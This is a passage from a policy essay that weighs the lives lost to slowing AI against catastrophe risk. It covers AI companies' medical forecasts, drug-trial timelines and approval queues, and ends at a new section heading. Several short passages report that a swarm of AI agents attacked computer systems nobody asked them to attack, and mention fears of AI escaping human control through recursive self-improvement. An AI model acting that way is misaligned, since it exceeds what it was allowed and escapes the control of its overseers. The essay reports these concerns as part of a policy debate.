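The comparison with drugs works well for smaller AI accidents with visible victims. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian makes the news, while the crashes it avoids go unreported, so a regulator might well hold back such a product for too long.

Patients waiting for a cure aren't always invisible, since they know they are ill and can campaign. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. The agency made experimental drugs easier to obtain, and it had already approved AZT, then the only drug for the disease, in a record 107 days. CEI treats this as the major exception to the rule that victims of delay are invisible. Alzheimer's patients could also campaign against an AI slowdown, but their case would be harder to make because nobody can name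 the drug that a future AI would discover, whereas the AIDS activists knew which drugs they wanted.

Patients who would benefit from faster AI development also have powerful allies. According to the critics, drug companies rarely quarrel with the agency that controls their livelihood. AI companies and their investors have been much more willing to oppose rules, and American developers don't generally need a permit for each new model, as drug makers do for each new drug. If caution won because the patients harmed by delay are invisible, we would expect to see more caution by now.

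The estimate for beta blockers was possible because the drug existed. Researchers knew how well it worked, roughly how many people had heart attacks, and when it could have gone on sale. Critics of the FDA could also compare American approval dates with British ones. A similar estimate might be possible for a delay in releasing a trained AI model, but not for a slowdown before training, because there would be no model to evaluate. If a cure for Alzheimer's arrived in 2045 after a worldwide pause, nobody could establish whether it would otherwise have come in 2044 or 2035, or whether the pause made any difference.

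Tabarrok's point about correction also reverses when the danger is extinction. Doctors can withdraw a bad drug, so it may be sensible to approve drugs a little too readily and monitor the results. Extinction caused by a superintelligence would be irreversible, while a government can end a pause that turns out to be pointless, though too late for those who died during it. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's reasoning, the right limit would then be far stricter than 2.5% for superintelligence, and perhaps looser for an AI tool that helps to design cancer drugs.

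The "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of delay is a good reason to suspect that officials pay too little attention to such deaths. It doesn't show how many of these deaths there would be, or how likely a catastrophe is. Anyone who has calculated the lives lost to a delay has already counted the unseen patients. If they still favour a slowdown, it is because of their figures, and the fact that the patients are unseen is no reason to change those figures.

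## What AI companies promise, and how they use the promise

Any estimate of the lives lost to an AI slowdown depends on a forecast of what AI would otherwise achieve. The boldest forecasts come from the people who build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, have all predicted extraordinary gains for humanity. But these forecasts don't settle how fast to develop AI. Amodei has made almost the same medical forecast since 2024 and has drawn very different policies from it.

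### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed forecast is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies of it at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would have no body, but it could direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

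How much AI would speed up medicine depends on what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. These returns are high when a field lacks good ideas and low when it lacks something else. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots.

Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a brilliant researcher. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that a huge increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments can slow or block work, sometimes for good reason. The laws of physics also set limits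 that no one can break. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

Biology suffers from slow experiments, poor data and complexity, yet he thinks the returns to intelligence there are high. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or the mRNA vaccine, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner, as CRISPR shows. Biologists had known about it as part of the immune system of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. The projects were often small and unfashionable, so money wasn't the main shortage. Most didn't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue many at once.

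Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first attempt.

He then says AI might help to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He says this is what would happen if everything goes right, and admits he had no rigorous method for drawing up the list.

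### What the forecast implies about delay

We can also use Amodei's framework to estimate how much a delay in AI would delay cures. Suppose ordinary research would find a cure in 50 years and powerful AI works ten times as fast. If the AI arrives today, the cure comes in five years. If the AI arrives a year late, scientists make one year of ordinary progress in the meantime, and the AI does the remaining 49 years of work in 4.9 years. The cure then comes after 5.9 years, so the one-year delay in AI delays the cure by 0.9 years, a pass-through of 0.9.

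More generally, if AI multiplies the speed of research by *k*, the pass-through is 1 − 1/*k*. If AI only doubled the speed, the pass-through would be 0.5.

If the limits on Amodei's list keep *k* small, a slowdown causes little loss. But a fixed step at the end does not change the loss from a slowdown. If every new drug needs five years of trials, a cure found 0.9 years late also reaches patients 0.9 years late.

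If AI would eventually prevent 95% of the 10.6 million cancer deaths a year, as Amodei forecasts, and a one-year slowdown delayed this by 0.9 years, about 9 million more people would die from cancer alone.

### Altman's abundance and Hassabis's cures

In *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025), Altman forecasts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. He says less about medicine than Amodei does. He expects people to go from being amazed that AI can diagnose diseases to wondering when it can develop cures, but he names no disease and gives no date for a cure.

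Altman also wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive because of AI. If AI had doubled the speed of research as a whole, a slowdown would delay discoveries less, because scientists would get more done while they waited for the better model. In the example above, the pass-through would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. But scientists' own impressions are weak evidence. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages had doubled or tripled too, though wages can lag years behind productivity.

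Altman proposes that developers first solve the alignment problem, by making sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people want in the long run. They should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keep any one person, company or country from controlling too much of it. Taken literally, this sequence requires a slowdown whenever safety research falls behind, but Altman doesn't mention that possibility.

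Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a *60 Minutes* interview in April 2025, he said that the end of all disease was within reach, perhaps within the next decade or so, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*. He was more cautious in his own post about the interview, writing that AI might "perhaps one day" solve all disease. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to the computer could make it 1,000 times more efficient.

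So far Hassabis has used this promise mostly to raise money. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reports that his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, raised $5 billion in November 2026, and that he said the money would speed up its mission to "Solve All Disease". Isomorphic Labs (2026) names Andreessen Horowitz among the new investors, so the firm that promotes Andreessen's manifesto now has a financial stake in the promised cures.

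The company's main tools are specialised models that simulate how molecules behave. A limit on frontier models would not affect most of that work, although it might slow the AI agents the company uses to reason about biology. Someone who believes Hassabis about drug design could therefore support a slowdown of frontier models without giving up much of what he promises.

### The same promise, a slower pace

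In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies stay ahead by securing the supply of chips, scaling up AI quickly and keeping key equipment from their adversaries. He argued for speed because powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of authoritarian governments, and the benefit to patients played little part in his argument.

By June 2026 Amodei was more worried about the pace of change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research.

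In September, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He added that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and that he had survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. These examples illustrate Andreessen's point about the cost of delay, but Amodei went on to argue that companies must slow down.

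He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which might outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

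He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too simple for anyone to use the time well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026 researchers had models worth studying. If a slower pace gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, he believed the risk would fall greatly.

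By the estimate above, one extra year would lead to about 9 million more cancer deaths if it delayed powerful AI by the full year. It would save as many lives on average if it also lowered the probability of catastrophe by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. Amodei can therefore believe everything he says about medicine and still prefer to wait. Waiting saves lives overall only if the probability of catastrophe is high enough to begin with. If it were one in a thousand, removing it entirely would save 8 million lives on average, fewer than the delay would lose.

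### Speed limits and their stated cost

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation in November. He still rejects a pause or halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

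Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models, except for safety work, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

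At 75 days each, the middle of Amodei's range, the waiting periods would add up to about a year over five generations of models and two years over ten. That is an upper limit on the delay, because developers could use older models to prepare the next one in the meantime. The waiting periods wouldn't stop biologists from using the new model, since they cover only AI research.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging the delay by the ground lost to competitors, and did not count the extra deaths that his own medical forecast implies.

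Others criticized the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to stop it. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently.

### Are they selling something?

All three men profit when people believe in AI. Even James Pethokoukis, who agreed with Andreessen about preventable deaths, warned that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!). Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to sales pitches.

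Amodei's calls for restraint have met the same suspicion. Quartz doubted that one company could both sell AI and restrain its pace. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and released two new frontier models that month. Anthropic's share price rose 5% on the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

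Amodei anticipated part of this problem in 2024, when he explained that he seldom wrote about AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. If he exaggerates the benefits, he makes a slowdown look more harmful than it is, which weakens his own case for one. But he could also gain from a slowdown. Le Pogam makes much the same charge as David Sacks, that new rules favour companies large enough to afford the lawyers.

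Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. An innocent explanation is that a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but a company that only wanted to look responsible might choose the same numbers.

### Promises without mechanisms

*Thanks For the Memos*, a blog post replying to Altman, dismisses his essay as "wish fulfillment" and says much the same of *Machines of Loving Grace*. It summarizes Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and muddling through. The post also suggests that Altman is telling governments they don't need to regulate him.

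This is a fair criticism of what both men say about safety. Altman doesn't explain how to solve alignment, and Amodei's 2024 essay deliberately sets aside most of the risks. It is less fair to Amodei on medicine, where he explains in some detail how AI would speed up research.

The weak point of his medical forecast is the evidence for a tenfold increase. Bacteria have many curious features, and most never became useful tools, so CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. A cleverer scientist in 1990 would still have needed experiments to find out which features would be useful. And when the same people make several discoveries, part of the reason may be that an early success brought them money, good students and freedom to try again.

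These doubts matter less than one might expect, because the number of lives lost to delay depends much more on whether AI eventually brings a cure than on how quickly it does so. If AI made research only three times as fast, a cure that was 50 years away would take about 17 years instead of five. But the pass-through would fall only from 0.9 to about 0.67, so a year's slowdown would still lead to about 6.7 million more deaths from cancer.

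The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI has great potential and that developers can build it safely, without arguing for either claim. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone, including China. Such a pause would remove the fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first. If Amodei still opposed it, he would have to rely on the benefits forgone and his confidence in safety, and the number of lives lost to delay would then matter a great deal to his argument.

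### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Twenty months later, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems, and few companies use AI as heavily. Amodei was wrong about the date but right that a big change was coming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work.

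Amodei said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. At the end of November that year, he wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human help. A million Nobel-level researchers presumably could, so powerful AI had not arrived. His forecast is hard to prove wrong, though, because he said only that powerful AI could come that early. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, having previously said three to five. Some of that change may reflect the time that passed between the two forecasts.

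Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out "novel insights". He didn't define the term, but the prediction looks reasonable because Amodei, his competitor, reported that models had advanced about as much in biology, physics and mathematics as in programming. It's too early to judge Altman's forecast that robots may do real-world tasks in 2027.

Less has come of the medical forecasts so far. In February 2026 Hassabis's company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. In mid-November it still described its first drugs as heading towards trials, and on 24 November WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reported that the first test in humans had not yet taken place, although the drug maker Merck had signed up as a partner.

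In 2024, Amodei thought that if AI advanced quickly, his list of predictions, including cures for most major diseases, might come true in seven to twelve years, or between 2031 and 2036. His September 2026 forecast gives the same years.

His own theory explains why the forecasts about software have been more accurate. A programmer can test new code within seconds and try again, but testing a drug in people takes months or years. AI's success with code is therefore weak evidence that cures will arrive on time, and nobody will know how well Isomorphic's drugs work until patients have taken them.

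## From a better AI model to fewer deaths

A drug designed by an AI model can't save lives until the developer has tested it on animals and people, won a regulator's approval, manufactured it and persuaded doctors to prescribe it. If a new drug needs ten years of trials, how much a one-year delay to the model matters depends on whether the drug spends those ten years in tests or waiting for them to start.

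### The path from idea to patient

Drug researchers begin with a target, usually a protein that helps cause a disease. They look for a molecule that blocks the target or changes how it behaves, improve the molecule, and test it on cells and animals. The version they decide to try in people, called the candidate, then goes through three phases of clinical trials. The table gives the FDA's figures, collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

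| Phase | What it tests | People | Typical length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Signs that the drug works, and side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Benefit over the alternative, and safety in a large group | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Planning, fundraising and recruitment between trial phases add time. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs, trials last a median of 8.3 years, and the whole path from target to approval takes 10 to 15 years.

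Two sets of figures imply that more than nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 fail. The FDA's figures imply that 6% or 7% get through Phase 3. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives success rates of 52% for Phase 1, 28.9% for Phase 2 and 8.1% overall, so a little over half of the drugs that reach Phase 3 would win approval. The two sets differ sharply on Phase 3. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review from September 2026, puts the chance of passing all three phases lower for cancer drugs, at under 5%, and the length of their trials at 10.8 years.

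Estimates of the cost of one approved drug range from $2.6 billion to a more recent average of $879 million. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières thinks the $2.6 billion estimate is far too high and says non-profit developers have needed at most $186 million, including failures. Much of the gap comes from how analysts account for failed drugs and for the cost of tying up money for years.

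Approval doesn't guarantee wide use, either. Bristol Myers Squibb expected very high sales of Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill it launched in 2022. Three years later the pill brought in only $291 million worldwide, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

So far AI has mainly shortened the work before the trials. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. If so, AI cuts between one and a half and three years from the ten to fifteen it takes to develop a drug. Once there is a candidate, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial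 for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

Companies' claims about early speed need some caution because outsiders can't easily check them. In an earlier, much-cited demonstration, a model designed molecules against a protein called DDR1. Critics objected that the published timeline left out the time spent developing the model, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

### Rentosertib

The best-documented AI-designed drug is Insilico's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and that no existing treatment reverses. Insilico's AI identified the protein TNIK as a target and designed a molecule to block it. The company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, according to its discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the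 drug safe enough to continue testing.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports the drug's first trial in patients, a Phase 2a study in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main question was safety, and the share of patients with at least one adverse event was similar in all groups, between 71% and 83%. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

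This result is promising but uncertain, since the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the highest dose is a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 ml, and the interval for the placebo runs from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of about zero to 240 ml. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The data on quality of life were inconclusive, and a 12-week trial of this size couldn't show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

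The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received treatment on 9 September 2026. The 320 patients, at 47 centres in China, will take either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. Those results would come more than four years after Insilico published the Phase 2a results in June 2025. AI took much less time to find the target and design the molecule.

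### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

A faster start would matter less than a higher success rate. The best-known evidence on success rates is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 drugs that AI-focused biotechnology companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results succeeded. That is above the historical Phase 1 average of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, four of ten drugs succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, this estimate is very imprecise, and the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

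AI might help in Phase 1 but not in Phase 2 because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether the body absorbs and tolerates it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a well-designed molecule fails if the target turns out not to matter. Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, thinks AI is still poor at choosing targets and predicting what will be toxic to people. Bender and colleagues, cited in the September 2026 review of cancer drugs, suggest that the Phase 1 results may owe less to AI, because most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less common anyway.

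How many lives better AI would save depends on which trial phase it improves. At a success rate of 8.1%, about 12 candidates must enter trials for each approved drug. Raising Phase 1 success from 52% to 87% would cut that to about seven, but only if the additional drugs that pass do as well in later phases as the others. If they are safe but don't work, they will fail in Phase 2 and patients will gain nothing. Doubling Phase 2 success would cut the number to about six by producing drugs that work.

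Haque and Sai-Palm presented a newer analysis, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at a cancer conference in 2026. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), it covered 117 AI-enabled drugs at 63 companies, and 60 of the drugs had got through Phase 1 and eight through Phase 2. These numbers aren't success rates, because many of the drugs are still in trials. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review from June 2026, warns against treating the presence of such drugs in trials as evidence that AI makes success more likely.

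### Approvals and failures by late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. Takeda reported success in Phase 3 in December 2025. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that about 70% of patients in the two main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo, and that the drug also beat apremilast, an existing treatment. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that it beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison. Skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027.

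Zasocitinib is an AI drug only in a loose sense. Nimbus and its partner Schrödinger started work around 2016 and relied on physics-based simulations, with some machine learning, against a target that Bristol Myers Squibb was also pursuing. Nimbus's head of research said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug is for psoriasis, which rarely kills, so even a great success would save few lives.

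China has a better claim to having approved a drug discovered with AI's help. In September 2026 its regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. A chemical screening method had found more than a hundred promising compounds in a library of 49 billion. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active in laboratory tests. The developers say they needed three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing its trials. The disease probably explains much of that speed, since COVID-19 patients recover or get worse within days or weeks, whereas a trial of a dementia drug has to wait years for the same kind of evidence.

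There have been failures too. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the AI company Exscientia and the Japanese firm Sumitomo developed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They dropped it after Phase 1, although it looked safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often stop developing a drug because of weak efficacy, competition or a change of strategy, and that AI-designed drugs have progressed through trials at about the same rate as others. Exscientia later merged into Recursion, another AI company. In November 2024 Recursion stopped testing its drug REC-4881 in certain cancers, but a year later the drug did well in an early trial for an inherited condition that causes bowel polyps.

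### Slow trials don't cancel the cost of delay

Suppose a new AI model lets researchers discover a drug in 2030. Trials and approval take ten years, so patients get it in 2040, and it then prevents 100,000 deaths a year. If a slowdown postpones the discovery to 2031, patients get the drug in 2041, and 100,000 people die who would have lived. If trials and approval took only five years, patients would get the drug in 2035, or in 2036 with the slowdown, and the delay would still lead to 100,000 deaths.

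A fixed lag between an AI advance and the drugs it leads to shifts the harm of a slowdown to later patients without reducing it. If trials take ten years, a slowdown harms almost no one who dies in the 2030s. It harms people who would need the drug in 2040, many of whom are healthy today. People who argue for faster AI to save patients who are dying now may therefore be right about the number of deaths, but they are mostly wrong about who would die.

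Slowing AI causes fewer deaths if trials are getting shorter for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a drug discovered in 2030 would take ten years to reach patients, but the same drug discovered in 2031 would take only nine and a half, because regulators have improved their procedures. Discovering the drug a year later then delays its arrival by six months, a pass-through of 0.5, and the slowdown causes 50,000 deaths. If better AI is what shortens the trials, slowing AI also delays the shorter trials, and much of this reduction in deaths disappears.

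Most candidates fail, so the expected loss from delaying any one of them for a year is much smaller, about 8,000 lives in this example if the chance of approval is 8%. But a slowdown would delay many candidates at once, and some of them would work.

### When drugs wait in line

The arithmetic changes if drugs have to wait for trials. If hospitals can start testing only 100 new candidates a year, 300 are already waiting, and laboratories add 120 more each year, then a success rate of 8% produces eight new drugs a year.

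If a slowdown cuts one year's new candidates from 120 to 80, the line ends that year with 280 candidates instead of 320. Hospitals still start testing 100, and patients still get eight new drugs. As long as the line never runs out, the slowdown causes no additional deaths, so the pass-through is zero.

But this assumes that all candidates are equally promising. Suppose instead that a better AI model produces candidates that are twice as likely to work. Companies would test those before the others in the queue and would get 16 new drugs a year instead of eight. Delaying the model by a year would then mean eight fewer drugs, and hospitals couldn't make up the difference later because they have no spare capacity for tests.

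If AI drugs succeed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, today's AI mainly supplies more candidates, which would save few additional lives in a crowded system. Amodei expects AI that would produce drugs with larger effects and drugs for diseases nobody has ever treated successfully. Delaying those drugs would lead to more deaths even with a long queue.

### Which picture fits drug development now?

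For most drugs today, the fixed lag is a better description than a single queue, because each company decides for itself when to start a trial and pays for it. Insilico took about 15 months to get from publishing its Phase 2a results to treating its first Phase 3 patient, and most of the remaining time goes on recruiting patients, treating each of them for a year and analysing the results. AI has also not yet overloaded the system. In the 2024 analysis, it had discovered only 67 of the 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%.

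Trials for some diseases, including lung fibrosis, already compete for the same patients, which creates something like a queue. Insilico is looking for 320 patients in China. Celea Therapeutics has begun a worldwide Phase 3 trial that needs about 1,100, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Celea Therapeutics Doses First Patient in Global Phase 3 SURPASS-IPF Trial* (2026). Rein Therapeutics, already recruiting in three countries, announced in June 2026 that it had enrolled 16 of the roughly 120 patients its Phase 2 trial needs (Rein Therapeutics, 2026). *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a separate American trial of rentosertib that would need another 60.

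Recruitment can be slow even for common diseases. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, treated the first patient in its Phase 3 trials in January 2026. It needs 1,572 people and expects to finish recruiting them in the first half of 2028.

If AI makes drug candidates cheap to produce, more of them may have to wait for trials and approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the drug approval system. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials for drug makers and would profit from more spending on them, also doubts whether trials and regulators can keep up with the science. If they are right, the harm an AI slowdown does by delaying ordinary candidates would fall over time, since additional candidates would only lengthen the queue.

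If AI found a drug that clearly stopped Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, its developer would easily find money and volunteers, and regulators have special procedures for such drugs. The drug would go to the front of any queue, so finding it a year later would still mean losing close to a year of its benefit. The pass-through is therefore likely to be close to one for the discoveries that would save the most lives, and lower for another variation on an existing treatment.

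### Faster trials as another way to save time

Amodei wants strict rules for frontier models and faster approval for the medicines they help to create. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often cause harm. That assumption has been sensible, since most candidates do fail, but Amodei argues that AI will make it less accurate.

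He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that they can switch as soon as the simulations are good enough. Software might predict how the body absorbs and removes a drug, whether the drug is toxic and which dose to use, sparing developers some animal tests and large trials of different doses. It could also build a synthetic control group, using records of similar past patients in place of some people on a placebo.

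Amodei also expects stronger drugs to need smaller trials, and the statistics support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. Suppose that changes in patients' lung capacity vary with a standard deviation of 180 ml, roughly what the intervals in the rentosertib trial imply. A trial with the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) needs

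**patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²**

A trial needs about 200 patients in each group to detect a benefit of 50 ml, but only about 50 in each group to detect a benefit of 100 ml. With a synthetic control group, it could recruit even fewer.

Smaller trials recruit patients faster, but a trial that follows each patient for a year still takes at least a year. To shorten the follow-up, researchers need a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In lung fibrosis, for example, lung capacity is a surrogate for survival. Amodei thinks surrogates are especially important for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells, where the outcome takes longest to appear. But a drug may improve the measurement without helping anyone live longer, and regulators may not find out until many people have taken it.

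Skipping Phase 3 altogether would be riskier still. By the estimates above, about 45 to 75 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 3 fail to win approval. If regulators approved drugs on their Phase 2 results, they would also approve these failures, which would be useless, harmful or at least unproven. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's reasoning, this may be worth the risk for advanced pancreatic cancer but not for high blood pressure, which doctors can already treat with safe, effective drugs.

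If modest reforms cut two years from the path between discovery and patients without approving more bad drugs, every new medicine would arrive two years sooner, including those discovered without AI. In the earlier example, a drug discovered a year late, in 2031, would reach patients in 2039, a year before the original date. Much of this reform doesn't require a more powerful AI model, so it doesn't raise the probability of catastrophe.

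Supporters of fast AI can fairly reply that governments could reform drug approval without slowing AI, and patients would then get the drug in 2038. Compared with that, the slowdown still delays the drug by a year and leads to 100,000 more deaths. The possibility of reform therefore doesn't justify ignoring the deaths that a slowdown causes. But reform is something else that people who care about those deaths can campaign for, and governments that slow AI have a particular reason to adopt it.

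The blogger saanyaojha points out in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that a new treatment has to get past insurers, hospitals and their purchasing departments as well as regulators. Faster approval would save fewer lives if those steps didn't speed up too, especially in poor countries that can't afford the drug.

### Would AI lower death rates before AGI arrives?

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, even if they achieved breakthroughs in medicine. New treatments would need long trials, and then time to reach enough people to affect worldwide death rates. Better AI outside medicine wouldn't change those rates much, because most people die of ageing and disease. He thinks a sudden rise in death rates around that time is more likely than a sudden fall, for example because AI helps someone make a biological weapon.

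If Bostrom is right, patients would see little benefit during the years when governments are deciding whether to slow down. A slowdown would still delay the benefit, as the calculation with the fixed lag shows.

His own model is more optimistic about superintelligence. It assumes that the chance of dying falls as soon as a launch succeeds, with no time needed for trials or manufacturing. Superintelligence might shorten these steps greatly, but if it still needed ten years to bring a treatment for ageing to everyone, hundreds of millions of people would die after the launch, having accepted the risk of catastrophe and gained nothing from it. Each year of delay would still mean losing about a year of the eventual benefit.

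If specialised AI or ordinary research produced a treatment for ageing before AGI arrived, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. If governments then put off superintelligence for 50 years to make it safer, people would face the present risk of dying for five years and about a tenth of it for the other 45. Their total risk would equal 5 + 45 × 0.1, or 9.5 years at today's rates, and most people alive now could expect to survive the wait.

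## Driverless cars, where the cost of waiting can be measured

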